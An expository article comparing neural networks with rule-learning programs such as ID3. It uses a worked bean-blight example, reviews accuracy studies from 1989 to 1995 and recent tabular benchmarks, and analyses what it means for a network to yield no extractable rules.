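# Neural Networks and Rule-Learning Programs Compared: What It Means for a Model to Yield No Rules

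## Two kinds of learning program and what each one delivers

In supervised learning, a program receives labelled examples and produces a procedure for labelling new ones. Two kinds of program have competed at this task since the 1980s. A neural network, or connectionist model, consists of simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A rule-producing learner creates explicit rules, each with conditions and a conclusion, that a person could apply by hand. From the late 1980s on, researchers trained both kinds of program on the same examples and compared their generalisation, meaning their accuracy on examples they had not trained on. The scores were often close. Advocates of rule learning then pointed out that accuracy does not measure whether a person can read what a program has learned, and that their programs produced readable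 rules while networks produced a table of numbers.

The comparison was possible because both kinds of program start from the same material. In *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) describe the common problem as using a set of examples with known classes to find a procedure that assigns new examples to the right classes. Each example is a list of feature values. In an invented set, a grower has notes on seven bean plants, and a plant pathologist has decided which had blight.

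| Plant | Spots | Wet month | Mould | Blight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | no |

Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, and the table includes seven of them. The missing combination, a plant in a wet month with mould but no spots, will be the new case.

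### From the table to rules

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, describes ID3, a widely used rule-producing learner of the period. He had developed it after the AI researcher Donald Michie set him a problem about chess endgames. ID3 builds a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class. At each step it picks the feature that removes the most uncertainty about the class. For a group with p positive and n negative examples, the uncertainty in bits is

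I(p, n) = −[p/(p+n)] log₂[p/(p+n)] − [n/(p+n)] log₂[n/(p+n)]

Entropy is 0 when every example in the group has the same class and 1 when the group splits evenly between two classes. The bean table has three plants with blight and four without, which gives 0.985 bits. Plants 5, 6 and 7 have no spots and no blight, so their entropy is 0. Plants 1 to 4 have spots, and three of them have blight, so their entropy is 0.811 bits. Because they make up four of the seven plants, the average entropy after dividing the plants by spots is 0.464 bits. The gain from testing spots is about 0.52 bits. The same calculation gives 0.13 each for the wet month and mould, so the test for spots goes at the root of the tree.

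Among the four spotted plants the two remaining features tie, at 0.31 bits each. Taking the wet month first, both plants from a wet month have blight. The two from a dry month differ, and mould separates them. The tree is then complete, and turning it into rules is mechanical. As Mooney, in *CS 391L*, his course slides on rule learning, explains, each path from root to leaf becomes one rule, and a later pass deletes conditions that do no work. For the beans, two rules remain for blight:

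- If the plant has spots and the month was wet, it has blight.
- If the plant has spots and mould, it has blight.

Anything else is free of blight. This is called disjunctive normal form (DNF), a list of "and" conditions joined by "or". The new plant has no spots, so the rules class it as healthy.

### From the table to weights

The simplest neural network is the perceptron, a single unit. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present, and outputs "blight" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Training starts with the weights and threshold at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. After a missed case of blight, it adds 1 to the weight of every feature present and lowers the threshold by 1. After a false alarm it does the reverse, and after a correct answer it changes nothing.

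Going down the bean table from top to bottom, over and over, this procedure makes ten corrections in four passes and then gets through a fifth pass without an error. What it delivers is four numbers:

spots 1, wet month 2, mould 2, threshold 2

The sums for plants 1 to 7 are 5, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2 and 0, and only the first three exceed 2, as they should. The new plant scores 4, so this perceptron classes it as blighted and disagrees with the tree. Spots have the smallest weight, although the tree tests them first. Someone who read the weights as a ranking of importance would therefore understand blight differently from someone who read the tree.

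If the same procedure works through the table from bottom to top, it ends with weights of 2 for spots, 1 for wet month and 1 for mould, and a threshold of 2. This perceptron also classifies all seven plants correctly. The new plant scores exactly 2, which does not exceed the threshold, so the perceptron classifies it as the tree does.

The learners disagree because the seven rows fit two of the 256 ways of assigning "blight" or "no blight" to the eight possible combinations of signs. These two differ only on the missing plant. The top-to-bottom perceptron computes "at least two of the three signs", which is an M-of-N rule. The tree and the other perceptron compute "spots, plus at least one of the other two". Which one a learner arrives at depends on what Shavlik and colleagues call its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to settle on some procedures rather than others that fit the data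 equally well. They observe that most rule learners favour short rules, while networks easily learn M-of-N functions, which can take many "and" conditions to write out.

A perceptron cannot learn everything a tree can. If the pathologist changes the verdict on plant 1, because all three signs together point to some other disease, no set of weights will work. Plants 2 and 3 together have spots twice, a wet month once and mould once, and so do plants 1 and 4. The two pairs must therefore have the same total score, yet plants 2 and 3 must each exceed the threshold while plants 1 and 4 must each stay at or below it. A tree can handle the change with one more test, but a network needs hidden units, which stand between the features and the output. One hidden unit could use the earlier weights of 1, 2 and 2 and threshold of 2, and another could respond only when all three signs are present. The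 output unit would then count the first in favour of blight and the second against it.

Choosing those weights by hand is easy for seven plants. Learning them is harder, because the table gives the right answer for the output, but the hidden units are never "told" what their values should be, as Smolensky (1988) put it in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented as a new procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. It first replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. It then sends a share of the output error back along each connection in proportion to the weight, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. After many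 passes, the hidden units respond to useful combinations of features that nobody specified.

A trained network can be too large for anyone to read easily. The hand-built bean network has eleven numbers, while the network that Shavlik and colleagues trained on soybean diseases had about 5,000 weights. It had 208 inputs, 17 outputs and a hidden layer one-tenth the size of the input and output layers combined.

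### Why rules were the wanted product

In the early 1980s, the commercial hope of artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that gave advice by applying stored if-then rules. The rules usually came from a "knowledge engineer" who interviewed a specialist at length. Quinlan gives the typical yield as a few rules per person per day, when a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. At three rules a day, one person would need more than a working year to produce a thousand. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called this the bottleneck, and it became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

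Specialists could do their work much better than they could describe it. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) therefore concluded, in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, that a program should find the rules from examples of experts' decisions, which experts give readily.

An experiment on soybeans made the case for rule-learning programs. In *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples*, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) built one set of diagnostic rules by consulting experts and another by running a learning program on diagnosed plants. According to Mooney, the consultation took 45 hours and the computing took four and a half minutes. On 340 test cases, the first diagnosis from the program's rules was correct 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the experts' rules.

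Those figures deserve some caution. Both systems could offer several diagnoses for one plant, and if any correct diagnosis on the list counts, the gap shrinks to 100% against 96.9%. The experimenters also picked the 290 training examples for their diversity from a pool of 630 and tested on the rest, so neither set was a random sample. Mooney asks his students what is wrong with this method and what the four and a half minutes leave out. One plausible answer to the second question is the work of choosing the features and collecting hundreds of expert diagnoses. Even so, the result was attractive to anyone facing the bottleneck.

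*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) prints the induced rule for purple seed stain, which has two alternatives. One lists eight conditions, including purple discoloration of the seed. The other requires only normal leaves, abnormal seed and normal seed size, and does not mention purple. That presumably worked because no other disease in the collection fitted the description, but a pathologist would hardly define the disease that way.

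The experts' rules needed numerical weights to capture how pathologists reason. The team split the evidence for each disease into significant signs, worth 0.8 of the total, and confirmatory signs, worth 0.2. A plant with every significant sign of powdery mildew and half of the confirmatory ones scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system also applied the induced rules by degrees. It averaged the scores of all the conditions in an alternative, so an unmet condition lowered the average without ruling the disease out, and it suggested a diagnosis only if the rule as a whole scored above 0.8. A reader would therefore need both the printed rules and the scoring scheme to have the whole decision procedure.

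The Illinois team wanted rules so that a person could see which conditions led to a diagnosis, correct a faulty rule, and add new ones piece by piece, and so that the system could explain its advice to a farmer. A rule format does not guarantee these benefits. Quinlan acknowledged that experts often found little that was familiar in trees induced for their own subject. He cites one large tree that was "totally opaque" until Alen Shapiro, in a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, reorganised the problem into nine small trees that made sense to an expert. A program can print rules that people do not understand, and Michie was among those who later tried to make understandability a formal requirement.

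### A rival community with a different idea of a result

Neural networks came back in 1986, when backpropagation offered a way past the kind of limitation that the altered bean table shows. Researchers had largely given up on the perceptron some twenty years earlier because of such limitations. The revival brought in new people, many of them psychologists who wanted to model the mind and cared little about building expert systems. Seymour Papert, in *One AI or Many?*, described a field split into competing camps, each looking for a single mechanism behind all intelligence. Allen Newell believed that all knowledge could be expressed as rules in a "production system". The connectionists, whose manifesto Papert took to be the book *Parallel Distributed Processing*, put their confidence in networks of neuron-like units.

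Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, recalls that for some years machine learning grew rapidly and "largely independently" in the two groups. In the paper's coarse distinction, rule learners produce discrete combinations of features, while networks adjust continuous weightings of their inputs. By that test, the soybean experts, with their weights of 0.8 and 0.2, belonged partly to both groups.

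Rule-learning researchers objected to neural networks because they wanted learning programs to produce rules that people could use and check. A trained network might diagnose soybean diseases very well, but an engineer could not copy its weights into a rule base, and a pathologist could not check them for mistakes. The network classified the plants without easing the bottleneck in building rule bases. Shavlik and colleagues, who worked with both methods, made a milder version of the complaint. They wrote that rule learning can produce interpretable rules and that weights are harder to interpret, though large decision trees can be very hard to interpret too.

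Many connectionists thought the purpose of learning was to find connection strengths that make a network behave as if it had the rules. They did not consider the missing rules a defect, because the network could behave this way without anyone writing them down. They also saw an advantage in this, because a network that stores facts about many individuals can generalise about almost any group of them on request, including groups nobody had thought to summarise beforehand. In psychology, connectionists took the idea further and used a network that learned English past tenses to argue that speakers might not have explicit rules in their heads either.

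The two sides were not always disagreeing about the same thing. Shavlik and colleagues point out that when the inputs and outputs can take only a limited number of values, every network is equivalent to some logical rule, which a decision tree or a DNF expression writes more explicitly. The first bean perceptron was equivalent to the rule "at least two of the three signs", and anyone can work that out from its three weights and threshold. The soybean network also has an equivalent rule, but nobody could find it by reading through the 5,000 weights, and it might be too long to use even if someone did find it.

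## How similar the accuracy was in the direct comparisons

The claim that networks and rule learners predicted new cases about equally well rests mainly on experiments published between 1989 and 1995. *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* (Mooney, Shavlik and colleagues, 1989) tested Quinlan's ID3, a perceptron and a backpropagation network on several large data sets. It concluded that the chance of classifying a new example correctly was "about the same" for all three. In 1991 Shavlik and colleagues replaced that paper with a longer one, in which the results range from a near tie to a gap of more than nine percentage points.

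### Five data sets and ten splits

Four of the five data sets in the 1991 study came from earlier work on rule learning. They covered soybean diseases (289 plants, 17 diseases), chess endgames (591 positions, won or not won), hearing disorders (226 patients, 24 diagnoses) and heart disease (296 patients, ill or healthy). The fifth came from NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text. Its input is a letter with the three neighbours on each side, and the learner has to predict the letter's sound and stress. For the main comparison the team kept only the "A" sounds, which left 444 examples and 18 possible answers.

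For each data set they put a random two-thirds of every class into a training set, trained all three programs on it, and tested them on the remaining third. They did this with ten different random splits. The table gives the average percentage of test examples that each program classified correctly, with the standard deviation across splits.

| Data set | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation | Backpropagation minus ID3 |
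|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 89.0 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 2.1 | 94.1 ± 2.5 | +5.1 |
| Chess | 97.0 ± 1.6 | 93.9 ± 2.2 | 96.3 ± 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Hearing disorders | 75.5 ± 4.4 | 73.5 ± 3.9 | 77.7 ± 3.8 | +2.2 |
| Heart disease | 71.2 ± 5.2 | 60.5 ± 7.9 | 80.6 ± 3.1 | +9.4 |
| NETtalk, "A" sounds | 63.1 ± 3.0 | 57.2 ± 2.0 | 66.4 ± 2.4 | +3.3 |

On chess, ID3's lead of 0.7 points is one or two positions in a test set of about 197. On heart disease, the network's lead is about nine patients in a test set of 99. In their conclusion, the authors repeated that accuracy was about the same, except on heart disease.

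They also ran t-tests, which compare the average difference between two programs with how much that difference varies from split to split. The network was significantly more accurate than ID3 on heart disease and soybeans, and there was no significant difference between the two on the other three data sets. This does not show that they were equally accurate on those three. A test set for hearing disorders had only about 75 patients, and scores typically moved by about four points from one split to the next, so a real advantage of two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The ten test sets also shared many examples, so the reported confidence levels, 99% for heart disease and 99.9% for soybeans, are probably too high.

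Counting errors instead of correct answers makes some of the gaps look larger. On soybeans, the network was 94.1% accurate and ID3 was 89.0%, so the network misdiagnosed about 6 plants in 100 and ID3 misdiagnosed 11.

Averaged over the five data sets, the network scored 83.0% and ID3 79.2%. About half of that gap comes from heart disease, the only data set with numerical measurements. ID3 chooses a cut-off for each number and tests whether a patient falls above or below it, while a network can use the size of the number. The authors suspected that this difference explained the heart disease result, but other teams' experiments with numerical data had given conflicting results.

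The perceptron did surprisingly well for a method that most researchers had abandoned. It beat ID3 on soybeans and came within two points of it on hearing disorders. In both data sets, weighted sums of the features could separate the classes perfectly in all ten training sets, so hidden units were not needed to fit them. The experimenters thought the most likely reason was that people had engineered the features with great care. Specialists had already worked out much of what mattered before any program was trained. Devising suitable features for chess endgames, for instance, had taken them considerable effort.

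The programs differed far more in training time than in accuracy. On average, the network took about 150 times as long to train as ID3. On chess, ID3 needed 33 seconds and the network more than nine and a half hours. On the "A" sounds, a single training run of the network took 65 hours, compared with about six minutes for ID3. In 1991 this was a good practical reason to try ID3 first, even if no one wanted to read the result.

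### What other teams called similar

Other teams ran comparable experiments and described them in quite different terms. Fisher and McKusick (1989), in *An Empirical Comparison of ID3 and Back-Propagation*, reported "distinct performance differences" across a variety of domains. The network was about three points more accurate on their two natural data sets, and it also did better on artificial problems based on an M-of-N rule. Weiss and Kapouleas (1989), in *An Empirical Comparison of Pattern Recognition, Neural Nets, and Machine Learning*, wrote that rule or tree induction "clearly performed best" on their problems. Their rule learner, PVM, beat backpropagation on three of four data sets, though never by more than a few points. CART, a tree learner much like ID3, beat backpropagation on two of the data sets and lost to it on the other two.

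Shavlik and colleagues cited both papers as support for their view that the methods were often comparable. Researchers could therefore describe a gap of a few points as a clear win in one paper and count it as part of a tie in another, without misreporting any numbers. Whether three points matter depends on what the classifications are for, and Shavlik's team had not decided in advance how small a gap had to be to count as equal.

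The small gaps did not always favour the network. Kattan, Adams and Parks (1993), in *A Comparison of Machine Learning with Human Judgment*, compared teams of people with commercial learning programs on a cheque-processing task. The people, ID3 and another tree learner were equally accurate, and all did better than a backpropagation network. A few years later, Mooney judged in *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* that comparisons had generally found relatively small differences. He listed exceptions in both directions: networks were clearly better at recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence, and rule learners were clearly better at forming the English past tense.

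*Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification* (Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor, 1994) reports the results of StatLog, the largest comparison of the period. StatLog tested about 22 algorithms, including rule learners, neural networks and statistical methods, on more than 20 data sets of industrial interest. No algorithm had the lowest error rate overall, and those that led on some data sets trailed on others.

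That result is different from a finding of similarity, though people sometimes treat it as more evidence for one. If a network wins by ten points on one data set and loses by ten on the next, the averages are equal, but the choice of method still matters a good deal both times. StatLog's smaller gaps are also hard to judge. *Statlog Datasets*, an online collection of results, warns that many of its figures, including some from StatLog itself, are single numbers without a standard deviation, so a reader cannot tell whether a one-point lead would hold on another random split.

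### Similar scores on different cases

Two programs can have the same accuracy but be right about different examples. In *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping*, Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri (1995) checked how far this happened with ID3 and a neural network. They trained both on 1,000 words from the NETtalk dictionary and tested them on 1,000 others, containing 7,242 letters. The network gave the right sound and stress for 70.6% of the letters and ID3 for 65.6%.

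| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ID3 right** | 4,239 | 512 |
| **ID3 wrong** | 873 | 1,618 |

The network got only 361 more letters right than ID3, but on 1,385 letters, 19% of the total, exactly one of the two programs was right. Given their scores, this figure could have been as low as 5%, if ID3 had been right only where the network was also right, and would have been about 44% if the two programs' successes had been unrelated. The programs mostly succeeded and failed on the same letters, but their answers differed on at least 19% of the total.

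For these letters, the trees' answers differed from the network's at least 19% of the time. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that a tree's readable rules describe what the network is doing.

The size of the gap also depends on whether accuracy is measured on single outputs or whole words. Each program represented the pronunciation of a letter with 26 yes-or-no outputs, which described things like the position of the tongue. On single outputs, the network and ID3 scored nearly the same, at 96.7% and 96.1%. On whole words, where every letter has to be right, the network scored 13.6% and ID3 9.6%. The network therefore pronounced about 40% more words correctly, which could truthfully be reported as a clear win.

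Shavlik and colleagues found that the choice of output code changed which program was more accurate. They used a larger NETtalk training set of 808 words, with the full range of sounds. When the programs had one output for each of the 115 combinations of sound and stress, ID3 scored 64.8% and the network 63.0%. With the 26-output code, the network rose to 72%, while ID3 stayed at about 65%.

Some of that gain may have come from a bigger network. The team used 120 hidden units with the 26-output code, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done. The team's usual rule, one hidden unit for every ten inputs and outputs, gives only about 30 for the other encoding. In their own trials, Dietterich and colleagues increased the number of hidden units from 40 to 160, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 70.7%.

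ID3's 65% also took some adjustment. Its first attempt with the 26-output code scored 49%. The team then had each tree report a probability instead of a yes or no, which raised the score to 56%. Pruning stops a tree from growing branches that lack statistical support, and turning it off while keeping the probabilities raised the score to 65%. These changes added 16 points, more than any gap between ID3 and the network in the five-data-set table.

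Dietterich and colleagues considered whether the network was ahead because ID3 fit its training examples too closely, because the network shared hidden units among its 26 outputs, or because the network picked up statistical information that ID3 missed. Only the last explanation held up. When they added a simple statistical procedure to ID3, it came close to matching the network. This supports tree learning as a method of prediction, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to read the result, since the complete procedure now consists of 26 trees and a statistical step.

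### Who ran the programs

In all of these studies, the researchers had to decide how much effort to put into each program. A researcher can easily weaken the baseline, the method a favoured one is compared against, without meaning to, for example by pruning a tree badly or giving a network too few hidden units.

The teams dealt with this in different ways. Shavlik and colleagues chose one set of network parameters after some early experiments and used it for nearly everything, because tuning by hand for each data set could have given the network an unfair advantage. They also converted every feature to yes-or-no inputs, which suit a network, except for the numerical measurements in the heart-disease data. They found that this slightly helped ID3, and as far as they could tell, other teams had not done the same for their tree learners. The journal editor who handled their paper was Quinlan,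 the inventor of ID3.

Dietterich and colleagues wanted to remove the user's judgement altogether, so they tried eight network sizes, with four sets of starting weights each, and chose the size that scored best on 200 words held back from training. They did not use the test words to make this choice. ID3 had no comparable search and ran without the usual kinds of pruning. Both policies are defensible, but they do not give the network the same chance of doing well.

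A disagreement about small training sets shows how much the training procedure can matter. Fisher and McKusick suggested that ID3 did better with few examples and that the network overtook it as the number grew. Shavlik and colleagues found the network as good as ID3 or better from the start. They attributed the difference to how the networks were trained. Fisher and McKusick had adjusted the weights once for each new example, while Shavlik's team had trained the network repeatedly on all the examples so far until it had learned them. Members of both teams had already discussed such problems in a joint paper, *Processing Issues in Comparisons of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Systems* (Fisher et al., 1989).

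The choice of problem can also favour one side. If the right answer is a logical rule, a program that searches among logical rules has an advantage. Michalski, whose AQ programs were among the best-known rule learners, also ran comparisons with his colleague Janusz Wnek. They began with what they called "logic-style concepts" in *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Subsymbolic Learning Paradigms* (Wnek and Michalski, 1991), then reported on three studies in *Comparing Symbolic and Subsymbolic Learning* (Wnek and Michalski, 1992).

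In July 1991 the participants in a summer school at Corsendonk Priory in Belgium tried another arrangement, in which researchers entered their own methods in a common test. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, describe three problems about imaginary robots. A robot has six features, such as head shape and jacket colour, and there are 432 possible robots. The learners had to recover these rules from a sample:

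- **Problem 1:** the head and body have the same shape, or the jacket is red (124 training examples).
- **Problem 2:** exactly two of the six features have the first value on their list, such as "round" for head shape (169 examples).
- **Problem 3:** the jacket is green and the robot holds a sword, or the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal (122 examples, about 5% of them wrongly labelled).

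Thrun (1991), in *International Comparison of Learning Algorithms*, announced the scores to a mailing list of connectionists that December. A selection follows, in percentages.

| Learner | Who ran it | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ17-DCI (rules) | Michalski's group | 100 | 100 | 94.2 |
| AQ17-HCI (rules) | Michalski's group | 100 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Assistant Professional (tree) | Cestnik, Kononenko and Bratko | 100 | 81.3 | 100 |
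| ID3 (tree) | Kreuziger, Hamann and Wenzel | 98.6 | 67.9 | 94.4 |
| CN2 (rules) | Kreuziger, Hamann and Wenzel | 100 | 69.0 | 89.1 |
| Backpropagation | Thrun | 100 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Backpropagation with weight decay | Thrun | 100 | 100 | 97.2 |

These results do not show a general tie in accuracy. On problem 2 the networks were perfect, while several rule-producing learners were close to useless. Only 142 of the 432 robots satisfy the rule, so a program that always answered "no" would score 67%, about the same as ID3 and CN2. Even these scores overstate how well the learners handled new robots, because the test covered all 432 robots, including those in the training set. One tree program scored 66.7%. If it fitted all 169 of its training examples, as an unpruned tree normally does, it was right about only 119 of the 263 robots it had not seen.

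A tree tests one feature at a time, and on this problem a single feature gives almost no information, because its effect depends on how many of the others have their first value. A network can count the first values using two hidden units, as in the hand-built network for the altered bean table. One unit can respond to two or more first values, and the other can cancel it when there are three or more.

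AQ17-DCI also solved problem 2, with a short, readable rule. The program could construct new features from the old ones, and one of these counted how many of the original features had their first value. The rule was that an example belongs to the class when this count equals two. The other rule learners failed because they lacked suitable features for expressing the concept, which is a smaller defect than being unable to learn it in any explicit form.

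The ranking changed on problem 3, which included mislabelled examples. Several rule and tree learners recovered the rule exactly, while plain backpropagation scored 93.1%. Adding weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small and makes it less likely to fit odd examples, raised that to 97.2%.

The organisers thought their results were less biased than those of a single person promoting one method, because each entrant advocated the technique they tested. UCI's *MONK's Problems*, the data's page in a widely used archive, repeats this judgement. The arrangement removed the old complaint that a rival had run somebody's program badly, and the scores suggest that the complaint had substance. Two teams ran the same tree learner, ID5R, on problem 2, and one got 61.8% and the other 69.2%. On problem 1, ID3 scored 83.2% on its own and 98.6% with windowing, which builds a tree from some of the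 examples and then adds ones the tree gets wrong.

But the entrants were not all advocates in the same sense. Kreuziger, Hamann and Wenzel, who ran ID3 and CN2, were roboticists at Karlsruhe assembling a library of classical methods to find out what the methods could do. AQR, their version of Michalski's method, scored 95.9%, 79.7% and 87.0% on the three problems, well below the programs from Michalski's own group. Those programs were newer, so skill in running them cannot account for all of the difference.

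Advocates also have more ways to help their own side. Michalski's group had five AQ programs, and for each problem they presented results only from those they considered better suited to it. They saw no reason to try their noise-tolerant program on problem 2, partly because other AQ programs had already classified every test case correctly. This is a sensible way to solve a problem but a generous measure of generalisation, because a group with several programs and access to the test results can report the best. The robots came from an earlier report by Wnek, Michalski and others, and Thrun, who ran backpropagation, had helped to set the problems. The extra effort that advocates at the summer school could put into their own methods was a source of bias, but probably a smaller one than neglect of the other side's method.

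### Why the scores were often close

One of the two explanations Shavlik and colleagues offered for the similar accuracy was that most reasonable methods that fit a given set of training examples may be about equally likely to be right about a new one. They connected this idea with a 1987 theorem by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. Roughly, a method that is guaranteed to compress its training examples into a shorter description will, given enough of them, probably learn something approximately correct. The theorem does not imply that all such methods will score the same on a few hundred examples, and their scores can be far apart, as on problem 2 of the MONK's set.

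Their other explanation was that the two kinds of inductive bias suit real categories equally well. Both kinds of program favour simple answers, ID3 by looking for a small tree and a network because its user limits its size. This explanation accounts better for the exceptions, because accuracy differed where one kind of program could express a category briefly and the other could not, as with rules that involve counting. Mooney adds that, averaged over every possible classification problem, no learner does better than chance on unseen examples, a result known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Success therefore depends on a match between a program's bias and the problems people give it.

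The problems in these studies were unusually easy to learn. Specialists had picked the features, and the features overlapped so much that Shavlik and colleagues could often discard half of them at random with little loss of accuracy. Very different programs could therefore find the right answer, because many combinations of features were enough to reach it. This suggests that the programs' accuracy should be less similar on problems where nobody has prepared the features.

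Mooney tested seven learners on a problem of that sort, working out from the surrounding words which of six meanings "line" had in a sentence. There were 2,859 features, each recording whether a particular word stem appeared nearby. The perceptron and a simple statistical method did significantly better than every tree and rule learner, whatever the number of training examples. Both add up weak evidence from all the words, while a tree or rule relies on a few. The rules were not especially readable either, since the DNF rule sets for the six meanings contained 841 conditions on average.

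### Where the similarity ended and where it remains

Neural networks have long been more accurate than rule-learning programs on images, speech and most language tasks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a large network in a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used image features that people had designed. Networks overtook the established methods of speech recognition at about the same time. Rules about single pixels are of little use for recognizing a cat, because it can appear anywhere in a picture and in any light. A network with many layers learns its own features, so specialists don't have to design them as they did for the soybean and chess data.

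Researchers still compare the two approaches on tabular data, where each example is a row and each column has a meaning, as in the bean table. *TabArena* (Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared current methods on 51 such data sets. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, still did well, but neural networks matched them when the researchers allowed more time for tuning and combined several versions of each network. Networks that had already trained on many other tables did best on the smaller data sets. The ranking therefore depended partly on how the researchers tuned and combined the models, much as ID3's score on NETtalk had depended on its settings.

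In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel, Nico Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, which a person can read, with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular data sets, in 68,500 runs. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature, showing how the prediction rises or falls with that feature's value, and adds up the results. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. This finding applies to data sets like theirs, and a person with a new table would still have to try both kinds of model.

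ID3 produces a single tree, whereas a boosted model in these recent comparisons may add up hundreds of small ones. Each small tree is easy to read, but nobody can follow their sum by reading them one at a time. This matters for the original argument because when boosted trees tie with a network, both models are opaque. The additive models are readable, but they present curves rather than the if-then rules that early advocates of rule learning had in mind.

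## Five things "no extractable rules" can mean

A researcher who says that a network has no extractable rules could be making any of five claims:

1. The training program prints no rules.
2. The network embodies no rule.
3. No short rule set in the chosen language matches the network.
4. A short rule set may exist, but nobody can find it at a feasible cost.
5. Somebody can find rules that match the network, but nobody can use them.

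Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, reading a program's output is enough to show that it prints no rules, but showing that nobody can use the rules takes trials with readers. One claim can be true of a network while others are false, so an argument for one may not settle whether the others are true.

### Programs that print no rules

The software in the accuracy comparisons didn't print rules for the networks, but a programmer can change that without altering what a network has learned. For the bean perceptron, a few extra lines of code could print a complete set of rules by running all eight combinations of signs and listing the ones that get the answer "blight".

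*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field of rule extraction to the late 1980s, when Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted if-then rules from a simple network to explain the system's reasoning.

The rules a program prints may also be only part of its decision procedure. The Illinois soybean system, for example, used a scoring scheme along with its rules.

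### Why a network with binary inputs always matches some rule set

For many networks, a short argument refutes the claim that the network embodies no rule. Suppose a network has N inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. Someone can run the network on all 2^N combinations of input values, write each combination that produces a 1 as an "and" condition, and join these conditions with "or". The result is a DNF rule set that gives the same output as the network for every combination.

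The first bean perceptron outputs "blight" for four of the eight combinations, so this method gives four conjunctions of three conditions each. They simplify to three shorter ones: spots and a wet month, spots and mould, or a wet month and mould.

Shavlik and colleagues also argued in the other direction, that a network with enough hidden units can reproduce any DNF rule set. A threshold unit acts as an AND gate if each of its k inputs has a weight of 1 and the threshold is k − ½. It acts as an OR gate if the threshold is ½ instead, and as a NOT gate if it has a single input with a weight of −1 and a threshold of −½. Networks, decision trees and DNF can all express the same 2^(2^N) Boolean functions of N binary inputs. The team used this to argue against the idea, for which they cited Smolensky, that networks operate on a separate "subsymbolic" level.

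The argument guarantees that a rule set exists but puts no useful limit on its size. The soybean network has 208 binary inputs, which have about 4 × 10^62 possible combinations of values. Most of these make no sense, because the inputs encode 50 features and normally only one input per feature is on. That still leaves up to about 10^31 possible descriptions of a plant. At a billion descriptions a second, running the network on all of them could take about 300 trillion years.

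The argument also concerns only a network's answers. Someone who says that a network embodies no rule may mean that no part of it stores one. The first bean perceptron computes "at least two of the three signs", but its weights are unequal and nothing in it counts signs. Another perceptron, with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, gives the same answers, and its total is the number of signs. The same short rule describes both, so the answers alone cannot show whether a network contains anything like a count. In this stronger sense, a network may well embody no rule even though a short rule set describes its behaviour perfectly. Psychologists who denied that speakers have rules in their heads needed this stronger sense for their claim.

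### What changes when the inputs are continuous

When a feature such as blood pressure can take any value in a range, nobody can list every input, and whether some rule set matches the network exactly depends on the conditions a rule may contain. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of rule. A propositional rule sets limits on one number at a time, such as "x is between 1 and 2". An oblique rule can also test a weighted sum, such as "x + 2y is at least 3". An M-of-N rule depends on how many of its conditions, of either sort, hold.

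A single unit that outputs yes when x + y exceeds 1 is enough to show how these languages differ. An oblique rule expresses it exactly with one condition. Propositional rules can only approximate it with a staircase, because their boundaries run parallel to the axes and the unit's boundary is slanted. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1, ten rules of the form "x is between 0 and 0.1, and y exceeds 0.95" mismatch the unit on 2.5% of the square. With 100 rules, the mismatch falls to 0.25%. Reducing the mismatch by a factor of ten takes ten times as many rules.

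Many modern networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit is either active or inactive. As long as the pattern of active units stays the same, the network behaves like one weighted sum. A finite set of oblique rules can therefore match a ReLU classifier exactly, with one rule for each pattern. But 30 hidden units have more than a billion possible patterns, although many may never occur.

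The networks of the 1980s used smooth curves, so the boundary between two classes could bend, and even oblique rules may only approximate it. A rule language that allowed any formula as a condition could remove this problem. But the network's own formula would then count as a rule, and the reader would still have to interpret the weights.

### Short in one language, long in another

A rule set exists for every network with binary inputs, so the useful question is how long it has to be. The answer can change enormously with the language. Take a rule that says yes when at least 5 of 10 conditions hold. A single threshold unit computes it, with a weight of 1 for each condition and a threshold of 4. It is also a single M-of-N rule. In DNF, the shortest version has one conjunction for every way of choosing five conditions out of ten:

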